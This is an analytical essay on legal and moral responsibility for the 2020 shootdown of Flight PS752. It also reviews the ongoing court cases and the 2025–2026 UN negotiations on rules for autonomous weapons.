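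Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, gives airliners additional protection. States added the article in 1984, the year after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It obliges every state to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". It leaves states' rights under the UN Charter unchanged, including self-defence, and does not mention intention or mistake.

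The United States and Iran signed Protocol I but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign it. The protocol's rules therefore bind these three countries only where those rules are also customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

| Rule | States bound by treaty | Status as customary law |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the target (Protocol I, Article 57) | Parties to the protocol, including Canada, Russia, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom | Widely accepted |
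| Presume civilian status in doubt (Articles 50 and 52) | The same | Disputed, especially how much doubt is enough |
| Review new weapons (Article 36) | The same | Disputed, though the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy |
| Use no weapons against civil aircraft (Chicago Convention, Article 3 bis) | States that ratified the amendment, including Iran, Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom | Widely accepted |

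Until 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual rejected a general presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. A revision that year told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military.

### Honest mistakes, recklessness and breaches by a state

Suppose an officer approves a strike on a warehouse where families have taken shelter. If the families arrived unseen an hour earlier and the officer had made every feasible check, the mistake was honest and reasonable, and the officer has not broken the duty to verify. If nobody opened last week's satellite image, which showed washing lines, the mistake was honest but unreasonable. The state has probably broken the law, although the officer has probably not committed a war crime. If the officer saw the washing lines, realised that families might be inside and approved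 the strike anyway, the officer acted recklessly.

Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Lawyers generally read the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) more strictly, because it requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. The statute also makes a mistake about the facts a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind, so even a careless belief that the warehouse held only soldiers could defeat the charge. The United States, Iran and Israel have not joined the ICC.

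A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under the general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations, and nobody has to prove fault unless the obligation requires it. The conduct of soldiers acting in an official capacity is attributable to their state even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Iran's statement that the operator fired without permission therefore does not help Iran avoid responsibility, though it may help the operator's commanders in a criminal court.

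### Sparrow's responsibility gap

These rules assume that a person held the mistaken belief. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons can undermine this assumption. He starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers this the least an army owes the people it kills.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The weapon has not malfunctioned, and may, for example, have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He then considers three candidates for blame.

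The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits. Even if they did not, a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for everything their grown children do.

The more an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander who sent it when it hits the wrong one. The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, since officers already accept responsibility for shells that go astray, but a commander's orders only influence what an autonomous weapon attacks and do not determine it.

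The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and that only something that can suffer can be punished. On this view, a machine that cannot suffer cannot be held responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

The argument depends on how independent the weapon is. A munition that attacks any radar on a stored list creates little gap in responsibility, because its programmers and commander can predict what it will attack. Sparrow had in mind machines that act on their own reasons, which today's searching drones are not known to do.

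### Replies from command and state responsibility

One reply is that commanders are to blame for the risk they take, even if they do not choose the victim. Someone who lets an untested dog loose in a playground is responsible if it bites a child. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends a poorly tested weapon into a town is responsible for what it does there.

Sparrow's argument survives this reply only when the tests were thorough, the commander was careful, and the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen. But that case resembles an honest and reasonable mistake by a soldier, for which the law also punishes nobody. Anyone who accepts blameless mistakes by soldiers needs a further reason not to accept them when machines are involved. In practice, though, a court can ask a soldier what he believed and why, and then decide whether the belief was reasonable. With a machine,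 the court would have to rely on records of the sensor data and the software's choices, if the designers had built it to keep them.

In law, "command responsibility" means a commander's liability for crimes by subordinates that the commander knew about, or should have known about, and failed to prevent or punish. This doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine cannot have the necessary state of mind. There is also no crime for the commander to answer for when a human subordinate makes an honest mistake. In both situations, prosecutors would have to base their case on the commander's own decisions.

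State responsibility does not depend on finding a guilty person. If an army's use of a weapon breaches the state's obligations, the state owes reparation, whether a gunner or a program selected the target. This is a strong answer to the question of who should pay, but it does not meet Sparrow's demand, because the taxpayers who fund the compensation did nothing wrong and no particular person accepts the blame. State responsibility also requires a court with jurisdiction and a state that will obey the court.

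### The proceedings over Flight 752

Flight 752 should be an easy case for these replies, because a person fired both missiles and Iran knows who he was. Even so, the proceedings have taken several different courses.

| Proceedings | Latest known state |
|---|---|
| Criminal case in Iran against ten members of the armed forces | All ten have convictions. The case was back at Iran's Supreme Court in January 2026 |
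| Case against Iran before the ICAO Council | On hold since Iran's appeal in April 2025 |
| Iran's appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) | The four opposing states replied on 27 March 2026. No ruling |
| Separate ICJ case against Iran under a 1971 treaty | The four states answered Iran's objections in May 2025. No ruling |
| Families' lawsuit against Iran in Ontario | Judgment for $107 million in 2021. Courts have blocked enforcement against Iranian property in Canada |
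| Families' lawsuit against the airline in Ontario | The Court of Appeal upheld the airline's full liability in August 2025 |

### The convictions in Iran

On the night Iran admitted the shootdown, its military prosecutors summoned people from the launcher's crew and from higher levels of the system, according to Mehr News' *جزییات جدید از سانحه هواپیمای اوکراینی*. They eventually indicted ten people of various ranks. The trial opened in Tehran in November 2021, according to Mehr News' *آخرین وضعیت پرونده رسیدگی به سانحه پرواز PS۷۵۲ اوکراین*. After two hearings, the court sent the case back to prosecutors, partly because it found fault with their decision not to charge others. Hearings resumed in December 2022.

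The court convicted all ten, sentencing the main defendant to ten years in prison and giving a shortest sentence of one year. Mahmoud Alizadeh Tabatabaei, a lawyer for a few of the families, described what followed in ILNA's *جزئیات جدید از پرونده جانباختگان پرواز PS752*, published on the sixth anniversary of the shootdown. The Supreme Court objected, among other things, that defendants from the regular army had received longer sentences than those from the IRGC. An appeal court then adjusted the sentences and asked prosecutors to investigate senior commanders. By then the commanders had died, and prosecutors closed that part of the case. The lawyer did not name them, but Hajizadeh, the IRGC's aerospace commander, was among those Israel killed in June 2025.

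The case returned to the Supreme Court, and the lawyer expected the court to take another five or six months. No decision appears to have become public since.

These convictions are hard to reconcile with Iran's claim that its precautions were sound and one operator defeated them. The launcher belonged to the IRGC, so the army defendants presumably worked elsewhere in the air-defence network. Their convictions imply that something outside the launcher also went wrong, but Iran has not published enough of the judgment to show what it was.

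Most of the families have withdrawn their complaints because they reject Iran's handling of the case. According to the lawyer, the courts never examined their accusations against other people. The families want to know who gave the order to fire and why. They also objected to the main sentence of ten years for 176 deaths. The lawyer argued that Iranian law treats defying an order in wartime as *moharebeh*, or waging war against God, and compared the ten years with the death sentence that an armed bag-snatcher can receive.

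### The cases against Iran

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought the dispute over Article 3 bis to the ICAO Council on 8 January 2024. In its response, as given in the ICJ's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (2025), Iran admits nearly all the basic facts, including the misidentification and the lack of authorisation to fire, but still maintains that it did not breach the treaty.

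The text of Article 3 bis weighs against Iran because it contains no exception for mistakes. Iran could argue that a state uses weapons "against civil aircraft" only if it knows the target is a civil aircraft. That reading would remove the article's protection in the cases where airliners most need it, because air-defence crews rarely shoot at something they recognise as an airliner.

The Council has not reached that question, because Iran raised two procedural objections. It said that the four states had never genuinely negotiated, since they insisted that Iran first acknowledge a breach. It also said that Britain had not proved that any of its nationals were aboard. On 17 March 2025 the Council gave each side 30 minutes to argue and then rejected both objections together by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran appealed to the ICJ a month later.

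Iran has some grounds for complaint. The text the Council voted on accepted Britain's role because Britain was "a State concerned in a disagreement", but the decision Iran received in April gave a different reason, that Britain was "specially affected". Brazil dissented, arguing that negotiation is hardly genuine if one side must admit responsibility first. But the ICJ dismissed similar appeals against Council decisions in 1972 and 2020, and in the later case the Council had also voted without deliberating. If Iran won on negotiation, the four states could presumably negotiate again and, if that failed, return to the Council. If it won on Britain's standing, the other three could continue without Britain.

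The case before the Council is on hold during the appeal, according to PS752 Justice's *The Case Timeline*. The four states filed their reply on 27 March 2026 (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). The ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* lists orders that set and later extended the deadlines for another round of written arguments, so a ruling on whether Iran broke Article 3 bis is probably years away.

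A parallel case over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 may affect the outcome. According to the American Society of International Law, the Council found on 30 June 2025 that Russia had breached the Chicago Convention. Russia has appealed to the ICJ, arguing in part that the convention does not apply during armed conflict. Iran did not make that argument in its application, but it reserved the right to add new ones. If Russia wins on this point, Iran could claim that it was in an armed conflict with the United States that night.

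The second ICJ case concerns the Montreal Convention of 1971, a treaty against attacks on civil aircraft. After failing to agree with Iran on arbitration, the four states filed the *Joint Application Instituting Proceedings* (ICJ, 2023). They allege that Iran did not take all practicable measures to prevent an unlawful and intentional offence, and they criticise its investigation, according to Al-Monitor (2023). Iran objected to the court's jurisdiction on 16 January 2025, which suspended arguments on the substance.

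This is the harder case for the four states to prove because it requires an "intentional" act. The operator meant to destroy the object on his display, but if he believed it was a cruise missile, Iran can argue that he did not intend to destroy an aircraft in service. The case under Article 3 bis does not obviously depend on what he believed.

Iran had itself relied on the same two treaties in 1989, when it sued the United States at the ICJ over Iran Air Flight 655. The United States objected to the court's jurisdiction, and the two countries settled in 1996 before the court had ruled. The closest precedent therefore includes no decision on what either treaty requires after a mistake. Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $300,000 for each Iranian victim who had been earning a wage and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting legal liability.

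### The Ontario judgments and compensation

In 2021 a judge in Ontario found that the missile attack on Flight 752 was intentional and an act of terrorism. Canadian law normally prevents people from suing foreign states but makes an exception for terrorism, so the families' case depended on this finding. Iran did not defend itself, which makes the judgment weak evidence about what the operator believed. A month later, the Canadian government's own experts reported finding no evidence of a planned attack.

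The court awarded the families $107 million plus interest and costs, according to CityNews' *Court upholds ruling requiring airline to compensate families of Flight PS752 victims* (2025). The families tried to collect the money from Iran's properties and bank accounts in Canada. An Ontario judge found that diplomatic immunity protected those assets, and in 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the families' appeal.

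The families have had more success against Ukraine International Airlines. Under a different Montreal Convention, which governs airlines' liability to passengers, an airline must pay proven damages of up to about US$180,000 even if it was not at fault. Above that amount, it must pay unless it can prove that its negligence did not cause the loss. In 2024 an Ontario court found that the airline had not properly assessed the risk of flying out of Tehran, so it could not limit its liability to that amount. The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling on 11 August 2025, and no later decision appears to have changed it.

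This does not mean the airline was more to blame than Iran. The airline had to prove that it had been careful, and it has no state immunity to protect its assets. Not knowing about the launchers near the airport did not excuse it, because the court asked whether it had properly assessed the risk with what it could have known. Lawyers for some of the families concluded that open airspace cannot be assumed to be safe.

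The Government of Canada's *Flight PS752* (2020) recorded that Iran promised early on to compensate families regardless of nationality. In December 2020, Iran's cabinet set the amount at $150,000 for each victim, or about $26 million for all 176. The airline owes more than that per victim, even without proof of fault. The Prime Minister of Canada also demanded a full account of the events, openness about the prosecutions and guarantees that Iran has prevented a repetition. A payment without an admission of liability, like the American one in 1996, would meet none of these demands.

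### Why a known operator has not settled the matter

It is known who fired, but responsibility for the strike is still unsettled. The operator may have made a culpable mistake, his commanders may have been reckless to put him beside an open airport, and the airline may have been careless to fly. All three could be true, and each court has examined only part of the question. Iran says the operator made an error, while the Ontario judge found that the attack was intentional. These accounts conflict over what the operator believed, and only Iran has the records that could help to settle this.

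Sparrow described a different problem, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. After Flight 752 several people may have met them, but some died before they could be tried, and the state that held the evidence also ran the investigation. The case therefore gives little support to his claim that autonomy makes responsibility disappear. It does weaken the reply that states can be held responsible, which is sound in principle, because no international body has ruled on Iran's liability. An autonomous launcher would probably have made matters worse by adding a dispute about what its software had done and a manufacturer with reasons to keep the code secret.

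ICAO has since changed the rules that let Iran lead the safety investigation. An amendment to Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, which governs accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest after a shootdown for the first time. It suggests handing the investigation to another state, according to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانوادههای جانباختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بینالمللی انجامید*. The amendment takes effect on 23 November 2028. An outside investigator would still need the armed forces' cooperation to obtain a launcher's data.

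## International negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons

The duty to verify a target applies to every weapon. Since 2014, states have discussed under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) rules specifically for autonomous weapons. In November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years writing a text, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

### A convention in which any state can block a decision

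The CCW consists of general provisions and five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. None of them deals with autonomous weapons. The last protocol to ban a weapon outright was the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Creutz (2026) notes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that this lets individual great powers block decisions. Human Rights Watch (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the rule to prevent treaty negotiations. In 2018, for example, a clear majority at a meeting of 88 states wanted to start negotiating. Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed this, and the meeting adopted only non-binding principles and recommendations, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain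 human control* (2018).

In 2016 the parties decided to create their expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document, because nobody had to agree that its contents would become law.

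The group held 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its report is officially dated 4 September 2026, but the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic way of continuing past a deadline.

### The elements of the report

In den Bosch outlined the adopted report to delegates the following week, in a session that the United Nations also transcribed. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), gives more detail on each element, although delegations changed parts of it before adoption.

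- **Characterisation:** The text covers any system capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target by itself.
- **Prohibitions:** The draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibited using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as that law requires.
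- **Restrictions:** States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should use the weapons only against military objects.
- **Control measures:** A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person. Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy or deactivate itself. States should also test the weapons, train their operators and take steps against automation bias.
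- **Accountability:** States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. States must have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

The prohibitions mostly repeat existing law, which already bars states from using any indiscriminate weapon. The restrictions would add more, but the draft introduced them with "should", which made them recommendations rather than obligations.

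### What delegations weakened or removed

The table compares the December draft with the September outcome, as the chair's remarks and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describe it.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| States shall not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Removed |
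| States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development removed |
| Compliance with international law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
| "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Removed |
| States should ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | It must be possible to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |

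In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Without that paragraph and the references to design, the text covers much less of what states should do before a weapon reaches the battlefield.

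The United States had already refused to accept the term "human control" in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The later wording attaches "human" only to "judgment". Greece preferred the original phrase but accepted the new one because the text clarified that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. Türkiye stated for the record that the new wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Dropping "context-appropriate" is not clearly a loss, since some participants had thought it made the phrase too weak.

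Changing "understand" to "possible to understand" could matter in practice, because a state could meet the new standard with a good manual that the crew never read. Human Rights Watch adds that the final text omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Those words were not in the December draft, so they must have been added to a later version and then removed. Traceability would have helped investigators, who often cannot reconstruct why a system selected a target.

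According to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text in September and also removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. The December draft called only for a person to assess the legal obligations, particularly those related to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, but still called the agreement "no minor feat".

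### What the parties and campaigners want

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. According to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, ICRC legal adviser Georgia Haines told NPR that the weapons do not understand context as people do, and that "the risks are incredibly high that there will be a misidentification of a target".

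The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes similar demands. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that the expert group never addressed weapons that target people, and warns that concentrating on legal compliance plays down the broader importance of human control. A weapon that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians might comply with the law, but the coalition would still want to ban it if it targeted people.

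Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the November conference launch negotiations. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria had argued in September that another mandate only to hold discussions would not resolve the remaining disagreements. It wanted legal clarity to keep countries from developing their own interpretations.

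The United States prefers non-binding guidelines and proposed taking five years to write them. Its delegation told the November conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons, RBC-Ukraine reports, citing the Guardian. The United States therefore seems to object to a binding obligation more than to human control itself.

Russia says that human control is important but that each state should decide what form it takes. It sees no convincing argument for new restrictions, and says that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm.

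Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). In 2018, Israel was among the states that wanted to explore the weapons' potential "advantages" or "benefits".

Reports differ on the positions of France and Germany. NPR listed both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, while the Guardian listed them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. A government can support negotiations and still hope for a weak result, which may explain part of the difference.

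### Whether existing law is enough

Russia mainly argues that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. This argument, like Schmitt and Thurnher's objection to a ban, has some merit, because the draft's prohibitions add little to what the law already forbids.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law leaves too much unsettled. The ICRC said in March that a new text should clarify how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and add measures for the particular problems they cause. Pakistan argued that delegations should judge a safeguard by whether it meets this century's challenges rather than whether the law already contains its wording.

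International humanitarian law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how long a drone may search for targets without supervision. One army might allow ten minutes and another two days, and both could claim to comply. Russia's proposal to let each state decide the form of control would preserve this uncertainty. A treaty could set a common limit, or at least require each state to set and justify its own.

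The case for new rules is therefore strong where a weapon acts on information that nobody can update. It is weaker where an attacker has neglected a duty that is already clear, such as checking what a building is used for, because repeating that duty in a new rule would not necessarily make the attacker obey.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

When the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, 76 states were on record as supporting negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Russia immediately blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. Observers include campaigners, international organisations and states outside the convention. No other state supported the demand.

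Once talks began, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states were willing to finish within a year, and the seven sponsors apparently wanted that too. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed task then shrank.

| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
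| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol |
| Later that night | The same, without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 02:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 03:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

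The drafting took place behind closed doors. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, since the Americans could have looked for a compromise and still wanted a weak one. Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations.

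The conference closed early on 21 November. Its decision gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

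Replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" probably matters less than the reaction suggests. Even under a mandate to negotiate a treaty, the parties would have needed consensus to adopt the final text, so Russia or the United States could have blocked it. Losing the references to prohibitions and to a binding protocol matters more. Supporters of a treaty now have to win agreement on both the rules and their legal status, and opponents can use the dispute over legal status to delay agreement on the rules.

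The decision still requires the group to write an instrument by a fixed date, whereas its earlier mandate was only to formulate elements of one. But the United States and Russia have the same objections as before, and two more years will not remove them.

### The General Assembly and other ways to a treaty

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December.

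An earlier resolution passed the full Assembly in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The later 163 votes were cast in a committee, on a different text, so the drop from 166 is not evidence that support has weakened.

Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding instrument in principle, but only 76 had endorsed moving to negotiations by September. Neither figure is the number of states ready to sign a treaty. Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, while negotiating requires it to decide which of its own weapons it would give up.

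Supporters also have a way to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the parties (now at least 65) agree, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. The 70 parties that favour negotiations would be enough if they all supported this procedure, but some may prefer to stay within the consensus process. The conference would have to agree on how to adopt a text.

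A third possibility is a separate treaty outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told the November conference that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Such a treaty could contain stronger rules, but it would bind only the states that joined, which probably would not include Russia, the United States or Israel. Russia and Britain argue for keeping the subject in the CCW, which Britain calls "uniquely suited" to it. The CCW includes major military powers, but this is an advantage only if they eventually agree to rules that restrain them.

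### The draft rules applied to three strikes

| Case | Do the rules cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A person fires a misaligned launcher, as near Tehran in 2020 | Not on the available evidence | The operator classified the target and decided to fire |
| People approve a target from an outdated database entry, as at Minab | No | People chose the building before launch |
| A drone searches an area and selects its own target | Yes | No person chooses the particular target |

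The draft would cover the first case if the launcher had an automatic mode, even one the crew did not use, because under the chair's reading coverage depends on what a weapon can do. Its provisions on training and understandable displays would then apply, and both might have helped the operator notice the misalignment. Even then, the draft would not have required Iran to close its airspace or give the crew a list of departing flights.

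The draft's measures against automation bias apply only to autonomous weapons, so they would not have covered the strike at Minab, where neither the missiles nor the Maven targeting system qualified. They would otherwise have been relevant, since staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The people who approved the school as a target were still bound by the existing duty to verify it.

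The rules are most useful for the searching drone. If states followed the December draft, they would have to consider before launch whether they could anticipate and limit the drone's effects. They would also limit its search area, flight time, targets and number of attacks. A short search in a small area free of civilian vehicles could meet these conditions, but a long search along a road used by civilians probably could not.

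However, the draft accepts self-deactivation as an alternative to a radio link through which someone could stop the drone, so a timer that disables the drone after 20 minutes might be enough. A timer limits how long the drone can make mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake made in the first minute.

### Where targeting support software falls

The draft rules do not cover targeting support software if a person must approve each attack, no matter how quickly they do so. An army could therefore avoid the rules by having someone press a button to approve each attack.

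Software connected directly to a weapon may be an exception. The December draft describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. If a command could switch off the approval step and let the software fire, the combined system would already be capable of attacking by itself. Under the chair's reading, it would then count as an autonomous weapon, although no delegation is known to have tested the wording on such a system.

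States discuss other military uses of AI mostly in separate forums, including the General Assembly and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, according to SIPRI. Before the Review Conference, SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align these discussions with those on autonomous weapons. Because the discussions are separate, no draft rules as detailed as those in Geneva cover software like Maven.

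In 2025 the United States, Israel and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution that set up a three-day meeting of states on the wider subject of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, but it objected that the 2025 text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.
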